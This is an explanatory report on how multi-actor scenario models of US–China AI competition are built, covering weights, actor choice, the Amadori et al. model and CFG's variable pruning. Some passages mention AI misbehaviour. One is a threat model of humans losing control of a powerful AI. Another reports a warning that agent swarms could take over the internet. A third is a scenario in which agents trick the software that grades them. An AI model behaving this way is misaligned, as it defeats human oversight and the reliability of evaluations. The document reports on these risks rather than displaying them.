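# Scenario modelling of the international AI landscape: how multi-actor models are built and how far their variable lists can be trusted

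## What a multi-actor model of AI competition consists of

Scenario modelling of the international AI landscape means working out, on paper or by computer, how states, AI companies and other parties might behave as AI advances, and what would follow. Governments use such models to test policies against possible futures. Researchers use them to find the conditions under which rivals become cautious or reckless. Most existing models concern a winner-takes-all race, as Han, Leibo and colleagues observe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), though real AI development need not follow that pattern.

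In late 2026 American companies lead the real competition. On the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare models over time, the highest-scoring public model on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic. The best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. At a September summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but achieved no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for human control of the technology,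 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a further meeting due in mid-December.

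### The parts of a model

This section uses an invented example to introduce the vocabulary. Two states, A and B, are racing to build AI systems of military value. A company in State A does most of that state's development. The modeller wants to know how likely a crisis between the two states is in the coming year.

The two states and the company are the *actors*, the parties in the model that make choices. State A chooses whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. State B chooses how much to spend on catching up. The company chooses how to divide its computing power between making its systems stronger and making them safer.

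The actors' choices change three *variables*, which are features of the world that can take different values. Each runs from 0 to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Closeness is 1 when the states are level and 0 when state A leads by a year or more. Secrecy is 1 when neither state can see what the other is doing and 0 when both can see everything. Haste is the share of the company's computing power that goes into stronger systems. A *scenario* is one consistent combination of these values, such as a close race with high secrecy and a hasty company. Modellers usually tell it as a story.

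The chance of a crisis is the *outcome variable*, the quantity that the modeller built the model to produce. A *rule* connects it to the other three:

chance of a crisis = 40% × (0.5 × closeness + 0.3 × secrecy + 0.2 × haste)

The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are *weights*. Each expresses how strongly one variable counts towards the outcome. The 40 per cent is a *parameter*, a number that the modeller fixes before the run; here it is the chance of a crisis when all three variables are at their worst. (Strictly speaking the weights are parameters too, but people argue about them in a different way, so it helps to keep the words apart.)

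With closeness at 0.6, secrecy at 0.8 and haste at 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.64 and the chance of a crisis to 25.6 per cent. If State A admits inspectors and secrecy drops to 0.3, the chance falls to 19.6 per cent, so inspections seem to lower it by six percentage points.

But nobody measured any of these numbers. If the modeller swaps the weights on closeness and secrecy and changes nothing else, the same inspections reduce the chance of a crisis from 27.2 to 17.2 per cent, a drop of ten points instead of six. That difference comes entirely from the modeller's choice of weights, and it would matter to a minister deciding whether inspections were worth their cost. Any variable the modeller forgot has, in effect, a weight of zero. The form of the rule matters too. Because this rule adds the variables, complete openness still leaves a 16 per cent chance of a crisis, whereas multiplying the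 three variables would have reduced that chance to zero.

Experts can disagree even about whether a weight should be positive or negative. The example treats haste as dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement on roughly this point. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which makes speed itself a source of instability. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long period before artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level or above across a wide range of tasks), when states have to guess what their rivals can do. If she is right, a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. A modeller who agreed with her could give haste a negative weight, and the same arithmetic would then favour speed.

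### Kinds of model

In the invented example the modeller simply stipulated what the actors did. Published models differ a good deal in where the choices come from.

To build a scenario set, experts list the variables they judge to be both important and uncertain, combine the values those variables could take, and write up a handful of consistent combinations as contrasting futures. The UK's Government Office for Science built five such futures from six variables in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

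A game model calculates the actors' choices from their payoffs, which are what each actor gains or loses under every combination of choices. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In *To regulate or not (2019)*, for example, developers need to complete a certain number of steps to win a race, and those who skip safety procedures can move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything they have earned so far.

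Feedback models describe how variables affect one another over time. The modeller sets the starting values and the strength of each effect, and the model produces curves showing how the variables change. The one-line rule above has no feedback, although the company's haste would affect State A's lead. The most important feedback loop in AI is that AI systems help with AI research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) builds this loop into a game model by assuming that research becomes ten times as fast, with the same computing power, between the start and the end of the period studied. The first half of the progress in that period then takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

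In an agent-based model, the actors are many separate pieces of a program, each with its own instructions. The inputs are those instructions and a starting population. The output is the pattern that emerges when the actors interact, which the modeller may not have written into the program.

People can also play the actors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* describes Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which participants play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The organisers supply the rules and the starting situation. Each session produces one sequence of events, along with whatever the players learn from taking part.

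Language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, can fill the same roles. In *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)*, they play two companies that choose between a safe and an unsafe action in every round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, the company that has made more progress wins a prize of 100 points, and an unlucky draw at the end can wipe out a company's whole payoff. The input is a description of the game, and the output is a record of choices that researchers can compare with people's.

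### Three claims that a result can support

Suppose a run of a model ends in a crisis. The modeller might draw any of three very different conclusions: that a crisis could happen, that it follows if the model's assumptions hold, or that it is likely.

A claim that something could happen needs only a consistent story that nothing we know rules out. Such a claim can still be useful. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that a mild preference for similar neighbours is enough to segregate a city sharply. The model did not show what had segregated any actual city, but it refuted the belief that only strong prejudice could do it. The UK scenarios are claims of this kind, and the likelihood of each story was outside the project's scope.

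A conclusion that depends on a model's assumptions still needs a correct derivation. Gan offers an unusually clear example of such a model because a table in the paper shows where the inputs come from. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three AI companies each decide what share of their computing power to put into research on stronger systems. A company that reaches the end of this period earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stood to gain. In the model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research shares.

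The 18 months is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and set their sensitivity to the contest so that they would choose that share. Only the 69 months is a result of the calculation. These are acceptable choices, and Gan writes plainly that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of anybody's risk. Gan also found that the method fails if the input period is shorter than about 13 months, because no degree of sensitivity then makes racing companies choose a half share. A reader can check all of this with algebra and a computer, without any facts about real AI companies.

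A model's results depend on its assumptions, so problems start when a result is stated without that condition. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that in the model the accord does not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up. Without the words "in the model", this conclusion would be a forecast about Google and OpenAI.

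A correct derivation cannot establish that an outcome is likely, because that is a claim about the world. In the invented example, the 25.6 per cent chance of a crisis holds if the rule, the weights and the values are all right. If a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are, the overall chance of a crisis is 0.3 × 25.6 per cent, plus 0.7 times the chance of a crisis if the model is wrong. The model contains no information about that last chance, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the total is between about 8 and 78 per cent. Only evidence from outside the model would narrow that range, however many times the model is run.

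The best evidence for a model is a record of correct predictions about things the modeller did not know when building it. A good fit to the known past is weaker evidence, because a modeller who knows the answer can adjust the weights until the model produces it, perhaps without noticing. A single forecast is also hard to check, because a 25.6 per cent chance of a crisis is compatible with either outcome. Testing it would require a series of similar races and a count of how many ended in crisis.

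### Why AI is hard to model

There is no series of past AI races from which to estimate a model's weights. In 2019, *To regulate or not* cited the lack of data on an AI race as its reason for modelling which outcomes are possible under which conditions. There is still only one race to observe, and it has not finished. Older rivalries are an imperfect substitute. In climate change, Han and colleagues argue, all parties bear one collective risk. Nuclear powers have relatively little to fear from accidents with their own arsenals, whereas many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. A weight estimated from the Cold War might not carry over to AI, and it's hard to see how one would find out in advance.

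The technology also changes faster than modellers can publish. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that leading AI systems complete on their own about half the time. According to figures that the Government Office for Science cites, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

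Much of the data a modeller would want is secret. Raschka's figure of 93 days compares public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The public gap also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag behind closed models of four months in a general comparison from May 2026, and of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. So even the size of a lead, about the most obvious variable a model of a race could include, has no single agreed value.

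Finally, the actors read the forecasts. A published prediction that State B will overtake State A within a year may lead A to spend more, negotiate or attack, and each of these responses changes the odds that B will overtake A. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A state that fears its rival is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike could attack preventively, even if no such strike is technically possible. Forecasts help form such beliefs. When a forecast fails, the model may have been wrong, or somebody may have believed the forecast and acted in time, and a record of hits and misses doesn't show which.

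## Choosing the actors

The choice of actors limits what a model can show, even before anyone writes a rule or sets a weight. The invented race between State A and State B had three actors because State A's company had its own choice to make. If the modeller had left the company out, haste would be either State A's decision or a fixed parameter, and no run could show a conflict between the company and the state.

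A party should be a separate actor in the model if it can make a choice that would change the outcome variable and its aims differ from those of the actor it would otherwise be grouped with. A chip factory that always does what its government wants may matter a great deal to the race, but the modeller can represent it as a variable, such as the number of chips the government has.

However, adding actors quickly increases the number of payoffs the modeller has to supply. A game with two actors and two options each has four combinations of choices and so needs eight payoffs. With five actors there are 32 combinations and 160 payoffs, and nobody has measured any of them. Adding teams to a race can also change how much risk each team accepts. These are decent reasons to model only two countries, as a game from the research organisation RAND does.

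### What two states leave out

A model with only two states cannot represent a company defying its government or racing another company from the same country. The second omission may be more serious. AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* has three leading American companies and one Chinese company. In early 2027 of the scenario, the best American company is about a month ahead of its domestic competitors, while the Chinese company is more than six months behind. The leader's American rivals, which a two-state model leaves out, therefore give it the most reason to hurry.

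Two-state models also omit third countries. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company builds the machines that make them. A modeller can treat chip supply as a parameter and lower it to slow the leader down. But the model does not show why Taiwan or the Netherlands would cut off supplies, or what either superpower might offer them to keep supplying.

Open-weight release gives a system to everyone, including the rival state. (The weights here are numbers inside the trained system, not the weights in a scoring rule.) AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that a state gains little by keeping its own systems secret if others quickly reproduce the best ones and make them widely available. In a two-state model, the release would look like a sudden drop in the leader's lead that no actor chose.

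### Superpowers, middle powers and a single factor

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, includes a wider range of actors. Its superpowers can compete in a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Much of the paper concerns what middle powers, which generally can't compete, could do instead. Companies have no separate role. According to a footnote to the paper's summary, private firms may help, but states are expected to invest on a scale that only they can manage and to protect the research with nation-state security.

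*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition of a middle power. AI Frontiers suggests the G20 without the US and China as a shorthand. That would exclude Taiwan and, as a country in its own right, the Netherlands. Amadori and colleagues single out both, along with South Korea, for their role in the chip supply chain. A definition chosen for convenience can therefore leave out some of the middle powers with the most leverage.

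The model assumes, but does not predict, that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI. Its conclusions depend heavily on this assumption, because a superpower has little choice but to race if the winner gets overwhelming power and no agreement can stop the race. Other researchers dispute that agreement is so unlikely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, depending on how bad they think losing control would be. Readers persuaded by these arguments can still accept Amadori and colleagues' conclusions, but only for a world in which diplomacy has failed.

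Most of the model depends on the claim that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. The four authors think this makes a world of fast AI progress easier to forecast than most things, because there is only one factor to follow. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, that factor is how good an actor's strongest AI is at improving AI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion by the same four authors, sets out the reasoning at more length. Under what it calls the dominance doctrine, human researchers no longer hold progress back once AI does the research. If chips or energy limit progress instead, AI may help there too, for instance by speeding up chip design and production. On this view, the leader's advantage can then only grow, until the leader can build weapons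 that overwhelm everyone else's defences, such as vast drone swarms, missile shields that defeat a nuclear counterattack, or cyberattacks that disable the enemy's means of retaliation. This position is called a *decisive strategic advantage*.

Simple arithmetic helps to show when an advantage would grow in this way. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. Now suppose research accelerates until capability doubles every month. After six months, the leader is 64 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind. The gap widens because progress has accelerated, and it would shrink again if progress slowed. It also reaches 64 times only if nothing leaks. If the follower could always download or steal a system three months behind the leader's, the leader would never be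 more than eight times as capable. Raschka measured a lag of roughly three months for the best open-weight model in December 2026. Companies that publish their systems are not actors in this model, but their decisions could limit the advantage that is supposed to decide everything.

From these premises the paper derives three outcomes of a race:

- One superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and dominates the world permanently.
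- People lose control of a powerful AI system, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.

Whether the laggard attacks depends on what it knows about the leader's progress. If progress is predictable, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggard will at some point realise that waiting means total defeat. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the speed of progress also matters. Very fast progress could catch China unawares, and very slow progress might never give the US a decisive advantage. Progress over months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond.

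If AI stops improving before it can automate research, no single factor dominates, and the paper lists risks instead of giving a detailed forecast. Middle powers are especially exposed to one of these risks, which is that they lose much of their diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies.

### What middle powers can do

The paper considers several ways a middle power might influence the race and finds none reliable. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably develop their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would have trouble defining exactly which AI research would trigger a strike, and it could not carry out the threat gradually, so a superpower might well not believe it.

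The argument about supplies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If a lead of months could decide the race, a delay of several years is enormous, and Taiwan might decide the race by supplying one superpower and not the other. The superpower it refused would keep its existing chips and might use force or threats to get more. But a modeller who relies on stockpiles or coercion to answer this objection accepts that more than one factor matters.

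That leaves what the four authors call the Vassal's Wager, which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches overwhelming AI capability first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing compels it to. If each of these had an illustrative 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the wager would succeed 24 per cent of the time. This low figure is not by itself an argument against the alliance, because a neutral country would also suffer from a world war or an AI beyond human control. The better comparison is between being the winner's ally and being a bystander, which requires knowing how superpowers treat the countries that depend on them.

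Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes aligning with a superpower as a bet, because the junior partner loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets and has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that develop advanced AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A model could represent such a partnership only if its middle powers could act jointly.

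### Does AI capability decide everything?

The opposing view is that the best AI is one asset among several. A state also needs factories, electricity, allies, and companies and armed forces that use the technology. Forethought, a research group, thinks it is unclear which country will develop superintelligence first and which would win the industrial expansion that followed. It advises middle powers to take advantage of the US's need for their help against China. AI Frontiers argues that if AI proves more useful economically than militarily, a lead creates strategic value only as the technology spreads through the economy, and ideally to allies. It is hard to spread the technology while keeping it secret.

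There are military objections too. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. It argues that there is a large gap between AI that wages cyberwar better than anyone does today and AI that leaves an enemy defenceless, partly because an AI has no reliable way into computers disconnected from outside networks. But the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian enrichment equipment that was cut off from the internet, probably on a USB stick, which weakens this argument. The argument from nuclear weapons seems stronger. IAPS lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons to doubt a decisive advantage, because even superintelligence would struggle to overcome it. The leading actor would need to be confident that almost no missile would get through, and it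 could hardly test that in advance.

Amadori and colleagues answer most of this by arguing that sufficiently capable AI would itself provide the factories, power stations and missile defences. They may be right, but the disagreement is then about how long a lead in AI takes to become a lead in everything else, and what rivals can do in the meantime. The single-factor claim is most convincing for the research race itself and least convincing for the step from the best AI to helpless opponents. Whether the claim holds also affects which actors the model needs. A modeller can safely leave out most of the world if capability settles everything, but if factories and alliances matter for even a few years, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands need choices that can change the result.

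### The state as one decision-maker

This report has so far assumed that each state wants one thing and acts accordingly. To assign payoffs to a state, a modeller must assume that it ranks the possible outcomes consistently, but a government may have no consistent ranking even if each person in it does.

Suppose three equally powerful groups in State A's government must choose between leaving AI companies alone, asking them for voluntary tests and requiring licences. The economics ministry prefers the options in that order. The security services want voluntary tests most and no intervention least. The lawyers want licences most, because they come with clear rules, and voluntary tests least, because a vague scheme could lead to arbitrary treatment. Two of the three groups prefer leaving companies alone to voluntary tests, two prefer voluntary tests to licences, and two prefer licences to leaving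 companies alone. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of payoffs for "State A" can reproduce them.

Real governments have leaders who can break such a circle, but leaders change their minds as different advisers prevail. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order on testing AI systems before their release. According to a comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the text was nearly identical to a leaked draft that Trump had earlier refused to sign, except that the review period was 30 days instead of 90. The commenter saw a victory for the administration's safety camp over those who wanted faster development. A model with two camps could explain the reversal by a change in which camp the president listened to, whereas a model with a single American actor would need some change in the country's interests.

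In 2025, AI Frontiers described both superpowers as internally divided over whether they are racing for military superiority, economic dominance or a larger sphere of influence. These aims call for opposite policies, since a state preparing for war with AI weapons would guard its best systems and one seeking market share would sell them. Winning might not end these divisions, and in *The three main doctrines*, Amadori and colleagues doubt whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally.

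### June 2026: a government overrules a company

The executive order set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced systems for up to a month before release. Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the most significant US step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. Because the second order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company withdrew both models for everybody.

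Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Transformer suspected a grudge in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, since the two sides had been feuding for almost a year over Anthropic's limits on military uses of its AI. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

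These events could be taken as partial support for the single-actor assumption. The company gave way the same day the government insisted. Two weeks later OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and applied to the use of finished models, not to research on the next ones, so they may have made little difference to the American lead. If states take firmer control as the stakes rise, as Amadori and colleagues expect, the assumption should become more accurate when it matters most.

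But the episode also affected people whom a two-state model omits. Foreign customers, including customers in allied countries, lost access without warning. For a middle power considering the Vassal's Wager, that is evidence about how a patron behaves. Stratfor also thought that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A state that wanted only to win the race would be unlikely to take that risk.

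A game model could represent the June order by making the government and the company separate players. The company knows more about how dangerous its system is and chooses how much to tell the government, which then decides whether to block the system. Such a game could represent both Anthropic's version, in which the government misjudged a small risk, and the official's, in which the company handled a serious one badly. The order would be harder to represent in an agent-based model, because the programmer must write rules for when the government intervenes. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In an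 exercise such as Intelligence Rising, which has separate players for states and developers, the person playing the government can improvise. A scenario set could include the degree of state control over companies as a variable, but it would not show how the government or the company had prevailed.

### September 2026: companies ask to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic also asked for a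 law that would let the government block unsafe models, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

In a two-state model, this could appear only as an unexplained change in America's speed or preferences. A game between companies, like Gan's, better explains why the words might change nothing, because each company still gains by going faster than the others. To explain why the words might change something, the modeller has to add a government that can impose a common limit and let the companies lobby for it. China would also have to be in the model, since the chip ban is meant to slow a rival state while American companies slow themselves.

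The modeller would also have to allow for doubt about motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. A frightened company and a company that wants to freeze its lead could publish the same essay, so rivals learn little from it. They learn more from commitments that require a company to give something up, such as Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which OpenAI said it would match. Musk's agreement is harder to interpret, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

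## Drawing up the list of variables and cutting it down

After choosing the actors, the modeller lists the variables. AI companies' calls for slower development, for example, can affect a model only if the pace of development is one of its variables. Even a short list allows far more combinations of values than anyone could write up as stories, so the modeller also needs a way to discard most of them.

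The usual method is *morphological analysis*, which means listing every combination of the variables' values and striking out those the modeller judges inconsistent. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017) traces the method to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who developed it from the 1930s onwards.

Suppose each of the three variables in the invented race between State A and State B has only two values. The race is close or distant, secrecy is high or low, and the company is hasty or careful, which makes eight combinations. A modeller who thinks that a company with a year's lead over State B has no reason to hurry would remove the two combinations that pair a distant race with a hasty company, leaving six. That judgement would be wrong if the company had close rivals at home, and a modeller who had left those rivals out of the list of actors would probably not notice the mistake.

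With longer lists, nobody can inspect every combination. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven variables with six values each, which have 279,936 combinations. The standard shortcut is to compare the values two at a time. Seven variables form 21 pairs, and each pair of variables has 36 pairs of values, so the modeller makes only 756 judgements. A list of 55 yes-or-no variables would have about 36 quadrillion combinations, but only 5,940 pairs of values. If two values cannot coexist, the modeller removes every combination that contains both. According to Ritchey, this check can shrink a typical problem by 90 or even 99 per cent.

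Ritchey allows three reasons for striking out a pair of values. The two values may contradict each other by definition, or the evidence may make them very unlikely to occur together. The modeller may also exclude a pair on normative grounds, but should do so carefully and openly.

### The CFG list

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method to write five scenarios at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG started with 25 variables, which it calls "parameters", chosen for *decision relevance*. A variable qualified if a change in it could alter major decisions, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement.

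CFG then kept nine of the 25 for *causal independence*. It dropped variables that it considered too far upstream, which matter mainly through their effects on other variables, and those too far downstream, which other variables largely determine. Each of the nine survivors is a yes-or-no question:

| Variable | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably perform well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
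| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast, whether or not anybody uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse that causes over 1 million deaths, over 100 billion in damage or changes of over 3% in election outcomes |
| Scalable alignment | A known method robustly gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
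| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anybody can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
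| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, set binding limits on developing the most powerful models |

The thresholds are a strength because readers can apply them to the present. An American lead of a few months, as in late 2026, counts as narrow, and September's White House accord does not count as a multilateral agreement. But yes-or-no answers hide large differences. Safeguards count as having failed whether the result is a million deaths or a small change in an election. Leads of one week and eleven months are treated the same, while a lead of thirteen months falls in a different scenario.

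CFG says it published all 25 original parameters, but the list appears to contain only 22: the nine it kept, ten upstream and three downstream. Readers cannot tell what the three missing parameters were or why CFG dropped them.

Requiring variables to be causally independent can work against choosing the ones most relevant to decisions, because the upstream variables this removes are often those that policymakers can act on. The upstream variables that CFG dropped include chip supply, a disruption of supplies from Taiwan and the security of AI companies against theft. It dropped security on the grounds that theft matters mostly because it spreads powerful models and helps rivals catch up. That is probably true, but a government can require companies to guard their models, whereas it can't simply decide that there will be no clear front-runner. CFG partly makes up for these omissions in its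 stories, such as the ending called Hot War, which includes an invasion of Taiwan.

CFG dropped one of the downstream variables, a decisive strategic advantage, because superintelligence would probably bring one. This assumes an answer to the dispute between Amadori and colleagues and their critics. Readers who think nuclear weapons or a shortage of factories would hold back the leader have no variable they can change to reflect that view.

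CFG describes the nine remaining variables as being as independent as possible, but not fully independent. For example, powerful open-weight models make misuse more likely, a long lead gives a developer more time to work on alignment, and an arms race encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Complete independence would be a strange goal, because every value could then coexist with every other and the consistency check would have nothing to remove. The modeller mainly needs to avoid including two variables that nearly always move together, since the second would double the number of combinations without adding a distinct future.

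### From 512 combinations to ten endings

Nine yes-or-no variables have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG states four rules for discarding some of them:

- **Alignment rule:** no worlds that lack both automated AI research and scalable alignment.
- **Rivalry rule:** no escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research.
- **Front-runner rule:** no clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement.
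- **Open-weights rule:** no powerful open-weight models together with inadequate guardrails.

It is easy to work out how many combinations survive. The alignment and rivalry rules involve three variables between them, which have eight combinations. With automated research, all four combinations of the other two variables remain. Without it, only one remains, in which somebody has solved alignment and the rivalry has not escalated. That makes five out of eight. The front-runner rule removes one of the eight combinations of its three variables, and the open-weights rule removes one of the four combinations of its two. These groups of variables do not overlap, so the fractions multiply:

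512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The rules remove 59 per cent of the combinations, much less than the 90 per cent or more that Ritchey describes. CFG used judgement to cut the number from 210 to about ten.

The rules also involve a good deal of judgement. The rivalry rule depends on a prediction that governments would probably not make AI a top national-security priority unless AI sped up its own development. For open-weight models, CFG says it left out worlds without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. This is close to what Ritchey calls a normative constraint, and CFG deserves credit for stating it.

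However, the code for the open-weights rule contradicts that explanation. As written, the rule excludes worlds in which open-weight models do not lead to large-scale misuse, but the code excludes worlds with inadequate guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Reversing the code would still leave 210 combinations, but different ones.

The alignment rule has a similar problem. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable, which is a reason to treat solved and unsolved alignment as one case when AI research isn't automated. But read literally, the rule discards the unsolved case, which was the actual situation when the project finished in April 2025. It would also discard much of the Plateau scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, where progress stalls and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. CFG probably meant to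 merge the two cases, which would also leave 210 distinct worlds.

The front-runner rule is the most confusing because CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year in the list of variables, but as at least a year in the explanation of the rule. Under the second definition, the rule would exclude a world in which one American company is a year ahead of everyone and there is no treaty. That world is consistent, and it is about the simplest way to have a clear front-runner.

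The definition in the list makes more sense. An American company that was a year ahead of everybody would also be a year ahead of China, so a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead can occur together only if the front-runner is not American. With a multilateral agreement, the front-runner could be an international project. Without one, the obvious candidate is a Chinese developer. An American company that trails a Chinese one is, arithmetically, less than a year ahead of it, so the rule seems to remove worlds in which China leads by a year or more. If a narrow lead means that the US must be ahead, the rule keeps those worlds, but they get the same value as a world with an overwhelming American lead. Either way, a reader cannot pick out the worlds in which China has won. Adding "China is ahead" as a third value would have solved this, but it would have raised the number of combinations from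 512 to 768.

Ritchey sees a benefit of the method in the way poorly defined concepts show up when the modeller compares them with others. Here they apparently showed up only after publication. Readers can find these problems because CFG published its definitions and rules, which many scenario projects don't.

The four rules also miss an obvious case. In 84 of the 210 surviving combinations, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine office tasks. Most modellers would exclude such a world, though somebody might defend it.

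More importantly, the rules mostly remove combinations without automated AI research. These made up half of the original 512 but only 42 of the surviving 210, or one in five. CFG's team was therefore choosing from a set in which AI can speed up its own development in most worlds. These shares are not probabilities, and CFG doesn't give any.

To choose among the remaining combinations, CFG sorted them into groups and asked whether changing a variable within a group would matter to policymakers. One group had automated research, a narrow US lead and no treaty. If the availability of open-weight models did not fundamentally change what happened in that group, CFG did not write a separate scenario for it. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and CFG changed the scenarios in response. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers thought a long standoff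 was also possible, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings. War and peace are not among the nine variables, so two very different futures can belong to the same combination.

The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with two endings each. It introduces them by asking only whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete, although it chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two dimensions. The other dimensions are still in the stories, but a reader who compares the scenarios by those two questions will not see them.

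### The first UK scenarios

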